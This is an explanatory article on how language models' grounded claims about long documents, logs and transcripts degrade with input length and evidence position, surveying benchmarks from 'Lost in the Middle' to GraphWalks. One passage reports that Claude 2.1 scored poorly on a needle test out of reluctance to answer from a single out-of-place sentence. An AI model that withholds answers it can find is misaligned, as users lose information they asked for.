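# How the reliability of AI claims about documents, videos and logs falls as the input grows longer

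## Claims about a long input and the ways they go wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about text that a user gives them. Law firms use them on deposition transcripts, engineers on production logs, and developers on the records of other AI agents. The models answer with claims about the material, such as that a clause appears in the second draft or that a part failed in March. These claims tend to become less reliable as the material gets longer. How much less depends heavily on the model and the question, and some studies don't separate the effect of length from the effects of other things that change with it.

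An invented case makes the terms concrete. A pumping station keeps a maintenance log, now 300 pages long, and the manager gives all of it to a model with three questions:

- When did the crew replace the shaft seal on pump 4? (The log gives the date once, on page 143: 12 March 2021.)
- When did the crew last test the backup generator? (The log never mentions a generator.)
- How many times has pump 7 tripped? (The log records 23 trips, scattered from page 2 to page 298.)

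### Tokens, windows and attention

Models read text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average at about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes the same ratio and 250 to 500 words per page. By those figures, the pump log is between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens long.

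In June 2023 no leading model could have fit the pump log in its context window. Epoch AI's data show GPT-3.5 Turbo with a window of 4,000 tokens that month and GPT-4 with 32,000 at most. In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo with a window of 128,000 tokens, which it said could hold more than 300 pages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had two million by May 2024, and Meta gave Llama 4 Scout ten million in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year over this period, with a plausible range of ten to fifty. By early 2026 million-token windows were common. Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long requests, as announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, so a 900,000-token request costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one. In November 2026 the software vendor Morph counted thirteen models with windows of a million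 tokens or more in its *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*. The pump log would fill a tenth to a fifth of a million-token window.

Nearly all of these models are transformers, and attention is the part of a transformer that lets one token use information from others. The model turns every token into a list of numbers and revises that list over many layers. In each layer, the attention step scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. For the model to write "12 March 2021", the tokens on page 143 must get a good share of the weight at some point. Because the total is fixed, every added page takes a little of it unless the model scores that page as almost irrelevant. This shrinking share is called attention dilution. Determining whether it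 explains the errors requires the exact formula and measurements inside models.

### Grounded claims

A grounded claim is a statement that the model presents as a report of the supplied input and that the input supports. Whether the statement is true of the world is a separate question. If the model adds that shaft seals of this type last about five years, it may well be right, but nothing in the log supports the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a procedure in which human annotators judge whether an identified source supports each statement.

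A later benchmark from Google, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is stricter. It passes a response only if every claim in it has support in the prompt or needs none, so a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one.

Judging whether a document supports a claim is hard even when the document is short. The documents in that benchmark average 2,500 tokens, and other language models do the grading. For the updated version, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compared its two judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans about 76 percent of the time, and GPT-5 about 72 percent. A judge that errs this often could obscure a real difference of a few points between short and long inputs, or create a false one. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) avoids this problem by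 filling a database with invented facts and using templates to generate documents from it, so he knows the right answer to every question in advance. However, templated documents are more uniform than those a pumping station would produce.

### Three ways to be wrong

A fabrication is a specific claim about the input that nothing in the input supports. "The crew last tested the generator on 14 June 2022" is a clear example, because the log never mentions a generator. Roig tests for fabrication with questions about things that appear nowhere in his documents. In a second test, which is closer to real records, he asks for details that a particular document leaves out, such as the name of whoever signed off a repair when nobody filled in that line.

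An omission is a relevant detail of the input that the answer leaves out. If the manager asks for a history of pump 4 and the summary skips the seal replacement, every sentence in the summary can still be grounded. Jacovi and colleagues saw that a model could exploit this by being vague. In one of their examples, a request for the main reasons behind a fall in revenue is answered with "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." They disqualify such evasive answers, but a detailed, fluent summary that lacks one important event would probably pass their filter.

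In misattribution, the model attaches a real detail to the wrong person, document or time. For example, it reports that the crew replaced the seal on pump 5 on 12 March 2021, when they worked on a different pump that day. This may be the hardest error to catch by spot check, because a manager who searches the log for the date will find it. Roig warns of misattribution across documents, but his scores do not separate it from other failures to extract a fact.

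The question about pump 7 doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. If the model answers 19 instead of 23, it may have missed four entries, missed six and counted two trips that belong to pump 6, or found all 23 and miscounted them. For that reason, Roig reports results on such questions separately from his fabrication score. Many researchers call some or all of these errors "hallucination", which hides the distinctions between them.

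### Decay, and why one curve is not enough

For a given model and task, let A(L) be the share of questions the model answers correctly when the input is L tokens long. Decay is the fall in A(L) as L grows. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) reports an early measurement in which the average accuracy of five models on simple true-or-false questions fell from 0.92 to 0.68 by 3,000 tokens, far below the models' maximum input length.

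One common summary of such a curve is the effective context length, the longest input at which the model still meets a stated accuracy. Epoch AI required 80 percent accuracy and combined two benchmarks, one on understanding fiction and one on retrieving a passage from a long conversation. In its data, which run to June 2025, Llama 4 Scout had a context window of ten million tokens but an effective length of about 460 tokens, while OpenAI's o3 had a window of 200,000 and an effective length of about 126,000. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 877,000, partly by extrapolation, since the fiction test stops at 192,000 tokens. Effective length also depends heavily on the task. The Gemini figure used an easy version of the retrieval test, with one lookalike passage in the conversation. With seven lookalikes, the same model reached 80 percent only at the 8,000-token setting.

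*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the window purely as an input limit, and treats retrieval, aggregation and chained reasoning as separate abilities that can each fail at a different length within the same model. Tests of small models in *SRRM* (2026) support this. A model with 1.5 billion parameters retrieved single facts perfectly from a list of 10 items and got 75 percent right with 100 items, but the models' ability to reconstruct the whole input fell much faster. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found a similar difference between two standard question sets. Adding irrelevant text caused a pronounced loss on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine passages, and little change on SQuAD, where one passage is enough.

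The most important distinction for the manager is between finding information that is in the document and inventing information that is not. At 32,000 tokens, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90 percent of Roig's single-document questions correctly, but it also made up an answer to 53 percent of the questions about things that did not exist. Anyone who tested it only with questions like the one about the seal would have been impressed, with no warning that it might make up an answer about the generator.

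A single model can also lose much more accuracy than the average. Across the eleven models that Roig tested at every length, accuracy fell by a mean of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.6, an open model from China, fell by 55.6 points, from 93.3 percent at 32,000 tokens to 85.8 at 128,000 and 37.7 at 200,000. It ranked fifth of 26 models at 128,000 tokens, so a buyer who stopped testing there would have thought it one of the best.

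Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, offer a formula that separates this kind of collapse from a gentle slope. Written with accuracy as the score, the relative drop over a step of ΔL tokens is

D(L) = [A(L) − A(L + ΔL)] / A(L).

They call a drop a cliff if D exceeds 30 percent and performance then stays below half its earlier level. For GLM 4.6, D is 8 percent over the first step and 56 percent over the second. Nothing was measured beyond 200,000 tokens, so we don't know whether performance stays below half. This needs checking because performance sometimes recovers as the input grows. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), two Qwen3 models dipped at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000, although the general trend was downward.

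### What else changes when an input grows

Suppose the model does well on a 30-page extract of the log and badly on all 300 pages. The full log differs from the extract in several ways besides length, and any of them could cause the worse performance.

A longer input holds more distractors, meaning material that resembles the evidence but does not answer the question. An extract from a log may contain one seal replacement, while the full log contains dozens, on other pumps and in other years. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber distinguish distractors from text that is merely irrelevant. Their question asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gives the best writing advice from a college *professor*. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the harm grew with input length. (Their employer, Chroma, sells retrieval software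 and so has an interest in long context windows working badly, but they published their code.) Some benchmarks confound length with distraction. *HELM Long Context*, by Mai and Attia, uses two question-answering tasks in which the length setting controls how many distractor passages go into the input, so longer inputs always contain more distractors.

The question itself may get harder as the input grows. Counting 23 trips in the whole log takes more work than counting three in an extract, for a person as much as for a model. Hong and colleagues point to Graphwalks, a benchmark in which a model traces paths through a network of linked items. A longer input means a larger network, so the model has more steps to get right.

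Evidence may also get sparser. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, argue that length describes difficulty poorly and propose describing it by scope and dispersion. Scope is how much of the input the task needs. Dispersion is how hard that material is to find, because it is obscurely worded, thinly spread, or stated in only one place. The date of the seal replacement has small scope, and its dispersion rises as more pages are added around page 143. The trip count is high on both. The generator is an odd case because there is nothing to find, yet an honest "the log does not mention one" depends on all 300 pages.

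Finally, longer documents often differ from shorter ones in subject and kind, as a novel differs from an encyclopedia entry. The set of models tested can also change with length, because fewer models accept the longest inputs. Roig tested 35 models at 32,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000, and the model that fabricated least at 32,000 was not among the 11.

### Lengthening an item and sorting items

Studies deal with these confounds in two main ways. Some keep the question and its evidence fixed and add text around them. Others compare different items that are naturally short or long.

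Levy and colleagues tested the same questions at different input lengths. Each question needs two facts, for instance that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. They wrote each fact into a short paragraph and surrounded the two paragraphs with padding to make versions of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The subject and the reasoning are the same in every version, so they can't explain a fall in accuracy between versions, but the padding can. They expected passages from unrelated books to be easier to ignore than paragraphs resembling the evidence, but for most models the book passages lowered accuracy more.

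Wang and colleagues sort items by their existing length instead of padding or cutting them, because they say those methods introduce artefacts of their own. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 short items from SQuAD and 500 long ones from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole stories. Its score fell from about 0.56 to 0.30 between 40 and 50 percent of the context window. This is weaker causal evidence than padding can give, though they regard it as stronger. The SQuAD items average about 1,000 tokens, which is under 1 percent of the window (the paper puts them at 5 to 10 percent), so comparing short items with long ones also means comparing two datasets. The drop falls within the range that NarrativeQA covers, so the switch of dataset does not directly explain it. But each longer item there is a different story with different questions, and the design does not rule out that the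 longer items are also harder.

Sorting does have a use. The manager's log will grow through real entries, which bring distractors and extra trips, rather than through irrelevant padding such as novels. Roig's design falls between padding and real growth. The templates and question types stay the same, but a longer input has more documents to search and more entries to count. His figures are a fair guide to what happens when an archive of that sort grows, but they can't be used to work out how much of the loss comes from length alone.

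## Experiments on where in the input a fact sits

To test whether a fact's position affects accuracy, researchers move one piece of evidence through an input and leave everything else unchanged. Any resulting change in accuracy is a position effect. For example, the date of a seal replacement might be on page 143 of a pump log, close to the middle. If the crew had replaced the seal in the log's first week, the date would be on page 1 and the log would be just as long.

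### The 2023 experiment

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the position effect famous. The experiment used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia. With each question, a model received a list of 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each, exactly one of which contained the answer. The rest were distractors, chosen by a search system as the passages most relevant to the question that lacked the answer. The researchers moved the answering passage down the list and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

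They also ran two reference conditions. Asking the question with no passages shows how much the model remembers from training. Supplying only the answering passage shows how well it reads when there is nothing to search through. The results for 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens, were as follows (percent correct, by the place of the answering passage):

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answering passage only |
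|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy forms a lopsided U when plotted against the answer's position. It was lowest with the answer in tenth place, at 53.8 percent, which is below the 56.1 percent the model scored from memory alone. A version with a longer context window fell to 50.5 percent with 30 passages. Some of this shortfall may come from the prompt, which told the model to use only the search results. A model that missed the right passage and followed the instruction would have withheld an answer it could have given from memory.

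The size of the dip varied widely between models even in 2023. The gap between the best and worst positions was less than five points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, but 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. LongChat did much better when the fact was at the start of the list, but hardly any better when it was at the end. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the smallest did better only when the fact was at the end, while the two larger ones did better when it was at either end.

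Search results usually put the best match first, so a model might have learned to favor the top of a list. Liu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the distractors and telling the model that the order was random, but the U-shaped accuracy curve remained. It also remained when they replaced the lookalike distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although every model then scored higher.

The other task used almost no natural language. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of long random identifiers, up to about 15,000 tokens, and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst on pairs in the middle, and with 300 pairs the accuracy of the long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent at its worst position. Stating the given identifier before the list as well as after it raised the model's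 accuracy to 100 percent. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so a model that gets the question last has already processed the whole list without it. Stating the question twice made little difference on the Wikipedia questions, where finding the evidence takes more than matching a string.

### Why later studies disagreed

Other researchers soon found different patterns. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with evidence near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) instead found that accuracy fell as the evidence moved later in the input. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94 percent of questions correctly when a short piece of evidence came at the start and 33 percent when it came near the end. With a longer piece of evidence, the fall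 was much smaller, from 84 to 65 percent. The larger fall for short evidence is a concern for questions about logs, where the evidence is often a single line.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, proposed that part of the disagreement came from measuring length in tokens. An input of 8,000 tokens fills one model's window and a sixteenth of another's. They used relative length instead:

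L_rel = L_input / L_max,

where L_max is the size of the context window. They tested six open models, with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, at seven relative lengths from 0.06 to 1. Three of their four tasks came from Levy and colleagues, including the one about who is younger than whom, and in the fourth the model had to track objects moving between boxes. The relevant text sat at the start, in the middle or at the end, with padding around it. From the accuracy at each place they computed

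- start advantage = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle
- end advantage = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle
- dip = the sum of the two if both are positive, and zero otherwise.

Averaged over models and tasks, the dip was strongest in inputs that took up no more than half the context window. Beyond that point, the advantage for facts at the start collapsed, and on questions whose answer the text states outright, the models did worse on facts at the start than on facts in the middle. The advantage for facts at the end remained. In a nearly full window, then, the further a fact is from the end, the more likely the model is to miss it. A smaller test with real Wikipedia pages and obscure factual questions showed the same trend.

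Veseli and colleagues also paired each question that needs inference with a question about one of the facts behind it. When Llama 3.1 70B got the fact right, it answered 76 percent of the inference questions correctly, compared with 42 percent when it got the fact wrong. When models had found the fact, its position affected the inference much less. Position therefore seems to affect reasoning mainly by affecting whether a model finds the fact.

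None of the six models had a window above 128,000 tokens, so applying the rule to larger windows is an extrapolation. If the rule held there, the part of the pump log most at risk would depend on the model's window size. The log fills between half and all of a 200,000-token window, so its earliest pages would be most at risk. It fills a tenth to a fifth of a million-token window, where the risk would be greatest around page 143.

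A 2023 result does not fit the rule. Twenty passages filled about 70 percent of the window of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo and under 20 percent of the window of its long version. The start advantage should have been weaker in the standard version, but the two differed by no more than 0.3 points at any position. One possible reason is that an advertised window can be a product limit placed on much the same underlying model. The lengths of the texts used in training may matter more, and Veseli and colleagues suspect that training mostly on short texts contributes to the dip. Researchers still dispute the cause. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a U-shaped accuracy curve from the architecture before any training, while Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, in a 2025 paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trace it to the kinds of recall needed for the training data.

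So relative length explains only some of the disagreement. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, conclude from earlier work that the effect's severity and shape vary with the model, input length and task. Nobody can tell which pages of a log a given model will neglect without testing that model on similar input.

### The 20-document test on current models

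Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test on eight models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and GPT-5.2. They drew 500 questions in each of four languages from MLQA, a multilingual question set, and put the answering document in the same five places as in 2023. They plot accuracy at each place, and tabulate the gap between each model's best and worst place. In percentage points, without extended reasoning, the gaps were:

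| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the curves are still U-shaped, but shallow. The larger models' gaps in English may not reflect position at all. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and the best of five scores will be slightly higher than the worst even if position has no effect. The two DeepSeek models' gaps of about six points in Arabic are harder to attribute to chance.

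The comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points somewhat favors the new models, because Li and colleagues filled out the list with random documents from the same dataset, while the main 2023 test used the closest matches a search system could find. Twenty documents also fill only a small part of a modern context window. The results are good evidence that large models no longer lose a fact in the middle of a short, easy list, but they don't show what happens in a 300-page log.

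Letting the model reason at length before answering flattened the curves further. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38 percent of them, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28 percent it failed to cite the most relevant document. They found no clear reason for the rest.

*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) accounted for the noise properly, though it tested older and smaller models. It used 800 of the original questions, each with ten passages, and tested every question with the answer in each of the ten positions. Pythia-2.8B, a small transformer, was 5.2 points more accurate with the answer at the start than in the middle (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 7.2), and 7.5 points more accurate with it at the end than in the middle (5.4 to 9.7). Two Mamba-type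 models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention, were also more accurate with the answer at the end than in the middle, but showed no such advantage with it at the start.

The layout of the prompt mattered about as much as the type of model. In a subset of 200 questions, a different template cut the transformer's start advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. Putting the question both before and after the passages gave a Mamba model a start advantage of 10.3 points, where it previously had none. A user who words the request differently may therefore get a different position curve from the published one.

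Current models can still strongly favour some positions in the input when the list is long and the task is open-ended. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models had to pick promising steels from a list of candidates. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the whole list at once, it chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 entries. Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list but also favoured certain stretches. Both problems were much milder when the candidates came in small batches. These are preferences rather than factual errors, but a manager who asks for the five most serious faults in the pump log is asking for the same kind of choice, and could get five faults from the early years.

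### Does position matter when distractors are everywhere?

Many commercial systems search an archive and give the model only the few passages that best match the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that the position effect is real but hardly matters in such systems.

A controlled experiment first reproduced the effect of position on accuracy. With one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.8, 79.0, 79.2, 79.9 and 82.7 percent as the relevant passage moved from first place to fifth. A second test varied the position of a hard distractor, a passage that lacks the answer but tends to mislead the model into giving one. The hard distractor also had the most effect at the ends of the list, where accuracy had been highest in the first test. It misled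 the model 36 to 44 percent of the time at either end and 28 to 34 percent of the time further in.

A search system tends to rank hard distractors highly for the same reasons it ranks relevant passages highly. For more than 60 percent of questions, the top ten results included at least one hard distractor. Moving the top results into the favoured positions therefore moves hard distractors there along with the evidence. When Cuconasu and colleagues compared several ways of ordering the top five results, none differed significantly from a random shuffle. Scores for Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 74.3 to 75.5 percent, with 74.6 for the shuffle.

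This is convincing for an engineer deciding whether to reorder search results. It also suggests that removing hard distractors is a better use of effort, because adding one lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score by six to seven points, while moving the evidence lowered it by at most four. But the experiments used simple factual questions and only five or ten passages, so there was little position effect to cancel.

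The result is also about average accuracy. Shuffling spreads the losses evenly over the passages but doesn't prevent them. The pump log is in date order, so if the model is weak on the middle of it, the losses will always fall on the same years. The log also has hard distractors, namely the seal replacements on other pumps. If one of those is on the last page, a model that favours the end may well report its date as the date for pump 4. That misattribution would be partly due to the position effect.

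### Which details are lost, and how many

Position and length are easy to confuse, since a longer input has more middle. Let a(p, L) be the accuracy when the evidence sits at position p in an input of L tokens, and let w(p) be the share of questions whose evidence sits there. The overall accuracy is then

A(L) = Σ w(p) · a(p, L), summed over all positions p.

The position effect is how a(p, L) varies with p at a fixed L, and the length effect is the fall in A(L) as L grows. The position effect determines which details the model loses, and the length effect determines how many. Either can occur without the other. A model could do equally badly at every position in a long input, or it could do worse in the middle by the same amount at every length.

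In the 2023 data the two interact. These are the scores of the long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo, in percent, with the middle taken as the 5th of 10, the 10th of 20 and the 15th of 30 places:

| Passages | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| 30 | 73.4 | 50.9 | 63.7 |

Tripling the length of the list lowered the model's score by 3.5 points when the answer came first, by 10.1 when it was in the middle, and not at all when it came last. A tester who always put the answer at the end would have concluded that length does no harm. Claude-1.3's score fell slightly when the answer was at the start or in the middle, and again did not fall when it was at the end.

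*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) tested position and length separately, using the same public data and a small newer model, Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy depended on the answer's position but not on the number of passages, over the range tested. With 20 passages, the model got 52.5 percent of questions right when the answer came first and between 32.5 and 40 percent at the other positions tested. When the answer stayed first, accuracy was 55 percent with 10 passages, 52.5 percent with 20 and 55 percent with 30. The test used only 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 points, but the contrast between the effects of position and length is large enough to be informative.

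But thirty short passages fill only a small part of a context window. In a separate test, Ghaffari and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 the same 100 questions with more and more distractor documents around the evidence. The model got 66 percent right at 4,000 tokens, 65 percent at 32,000 and 57 percent at 512,000. The researchers did not break these scores down by position, so the test does not show whether the additional errors came from questions whose evidence was in the middle of the input.

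The experiments above either used questions whose evidence is in one place or did not track where the evidence was. The 23 trips of pump 7 are scattered from page 2 to page 298, and for such questions the distance between the facts matters too. Tian, Li and colleagues tested nine models on inputs of about 32,000 tokens, each containing ten relevant items (*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, 2024). In one set of tests, they kept the ten items together and moved them as a block. Qwen 2.5 7B's performance dropped severely when the block was in the middle of the input, while the 14-billion-parameter version and the commercial models were much steadier.

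In the other set they kept the length constant and spread the ten items apart. On tasks that amount to finding entries in a table or passages in an encyclopedia, the share of items the models found dropped sharply at first as the spacing grew, then more slowly. Larger models did only slightly better, and the commercial ones showed the same trend. A model that can reliably find a single seal replacement on page 143 may therefore miss several of the trips. The placement of the question mattered here too, with GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 14B doing much worse on the table task when the question came only after the data than when it came before.

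## Tests that hide a fact in a long text

Most published claims about long context windows rest on tests that vary both the position of a fact in a text, as the position experiments do, and the length of the text. The original is the needle-in-a-haystack test, or needle test, which the software developer Greg Kamradt popularised in November 2023, within days of the announcement of GPT-4 Turbo.

### The original test

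A single trial has five steps:

1. Join filler text together until it reaches a chosen length. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham.
2. Write one unrelated sentence, the needle. Kamradt's needle was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.
3. Insert the needle at a chosen depth, where 0 percent is the start of the text and 100 percent is the end.
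4. Give the model the whole text and ask for the best thing to do in San Francisco.
5. Compare the answer with the needle. Kamradt had another model do this.

Testers repeat the trial with different text lengths and different positions for the hidden fact, then plot the results on a grid, usually coloured from green for success to red for failure. GPT-4 Turbo did well on texts of up to about 73,000 tokens. In longer texts it missed the fact more often, mainly when the fact was between 7 and 50 percent of the way through.

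By March 2024, failures on these tests had almost disappeared. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 gave a recall above 99.7 percent at up to a million tokens, and Anthropic put Claude 3 Opus above 99 percent. The test only measures whether a model can find a known sentence, but as Chroma pointed out in 2025, near-perfect scores led many to assume that models do equally well on long-context tasks of every kind. The assumption is understandable, because a chart that is green at every depth and every length the model accepts looks like a complete check of the context window.

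Kamradt's grid uses only one kind of question, and it is an easy kind. The model can find the needle by matching words, because the question and the needle share the phrase "best thing to do in San Francisco" and nothing in the filler resembles the needle. The needle also looks out of place. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus's answers sometimes included a remark that the needle seemed to have been inserted artificially. The entry for the seal on pump 4 in the pump log is harder to pick out because it looks like every other seal entry.

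A needle score also depends on how willing the model is to answer. Claude 2.1 did badly on Kamradt's test, and in December 2023 Anthropic raised its score on a similar one from 27 to 98 percent by starting the model's answer with a phrase that introduced the most relevant sentence in the text. Anthropic attributed the low score to the model's reluctance to answer from a single sentence that did not fit its surroundings. The model could find the needle all along, so differences in score can reflect differences in caution.

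### Harder questions about the same filler

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) made the questions harder in *RULER*, a set of 13 tasks, some of which hide several needles. In one task, multiple sentences each give a different "magic number" for the same word, and the model has to list all the numbers.

Another task hides a chain of variable assignments in the text. One line sets X1 to 12345, a later line sets X2 equal to X1, a third sets X3 equal to X2, and the model must name every variable that holds 12345. Only the first line contains 12345, so the model can't find the other two by searching for that number. In a counting task, the model gets a long list of words and must return the ten that occur most often.

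The scores come from an earlier generation of models. All 17 models in the study accepted at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all did almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but only about half performed acceptably overall at that length. GPT-4's average over the tasks fell from 96.6 percent at 4,000 tokens to 81.2 percent at 128,000. Part of that fall comes from tasks that get harder as they get longer, such as the word count.

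*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) returns to a single needle and removes the words it shares with the question. In one item, the needle is a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The answer is Yuki, because the opera house is in Dresden. No important word of the question appears in the needle, so the model has to supply that connection from its own knowledge while it searches.

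GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. These results are stronger evidence about the effect of length than RULER's average, because only the filler grows. The high short-text scores also rule out missing knowledge of the opera house's location as the cause of the drop.

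The manager probably won't phrase a question the way the crew phrased the entry. If the manager asks when the crew last fixed a leak on pump 4 and the log says "replaced shaft seal", the model has to connect the two, as in NoLiMa. It also has to pick the right pump, which NoLiMa doesn't test because it hides only one needle.

### Lookalikes and links

Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, tests whether a model can pick out one passage from several similar ones in a long input. Vodrahalli and colleagues at Google (2024) described the test in *Michelangelo*, and OpenAI published its own version in 2025. The input is a long conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs or a blog post about rocks, and repeats some of the requests. In the eight-needle version, the user asks for a poem about tapirs eight times and gets eight different poems.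 At the end, the model has to reproduce one of them, for example the sixth. Software scores how closely the response matches the right poem, from 0 to 1.

All eight poems mention tapirs, so the model can't find the right one by matching words alone. It also has to keep track of their order. An equivalent question about the pump log is on what date pump 7 tripped for the sixth time. A model that gives the date of the fifth trip has made a misattribution. MRCR is one of the few long-context tests that systematically give models the chance to make this error. However, its score doesn't distinguish misattribution from fabrication, because a faithful copy of the wrong poem and a poem the model made up both get low marks.

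In June 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0 percent on this test, averaged over inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and 16.4 percent at a million tokens. The second score is little better than guessing, since a model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would be exactly right 12.5 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predecessor had passed the plain needle test at a million tokens more than a year earlier, though.

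GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4.1 in 2025, has no filler at all. The input is a long list of one-way links between nodes, whose names are random strings of digits and letters. Suppose the list contains these four links among thousands of others:

a3 → 7f, a3 → e0, 7f → c1, e0 → 42.

One type of question asks which nodes lie a given number of steps from a starting node. The nodes two steps from a3 are c1 and 42. Working outwards one step at a time is called breadth-first search (BFS). The other type asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. The parents of c1 are 7f and any other nodes that link to c1 elsewhere in the list. A question about parents takes one pass over the list, while a BFS question takes a new search for every node the model reaches.

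The usual score is F1, which penalises both missing nodes and wrong ones:

F1 = 2C / (R + T),

where C is the number of correct nodes in the answer, R is the number of nodes in the answer, and T is the number of nodes the answer should contain. If a node has ten parents and the model lists nine of them, F1 is 18/19, or about 0.95. If it lists all ten and adds one that isn't a parent, F1 is 20/21, which also rounds to 0.95. A manager would care about the difference, because the first answer has an omission and the second has a false claim.

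When no node qualifies and the model correctly returns nothing, T and R are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the published metric scored such answers as 0. A model that invented a list got the same score. Anthropic gives the correct empty answer full marks. It also rewrote the BFS prompt to ask for nodes at exactly the stated distance, because the original could also mean every node up to that distance.

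### How current models score

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, released in June 2026. Anthropic ran GraphWalks on Mythos 5 and printed the results beside those of three other models (F1, in percent):

| Model | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
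| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

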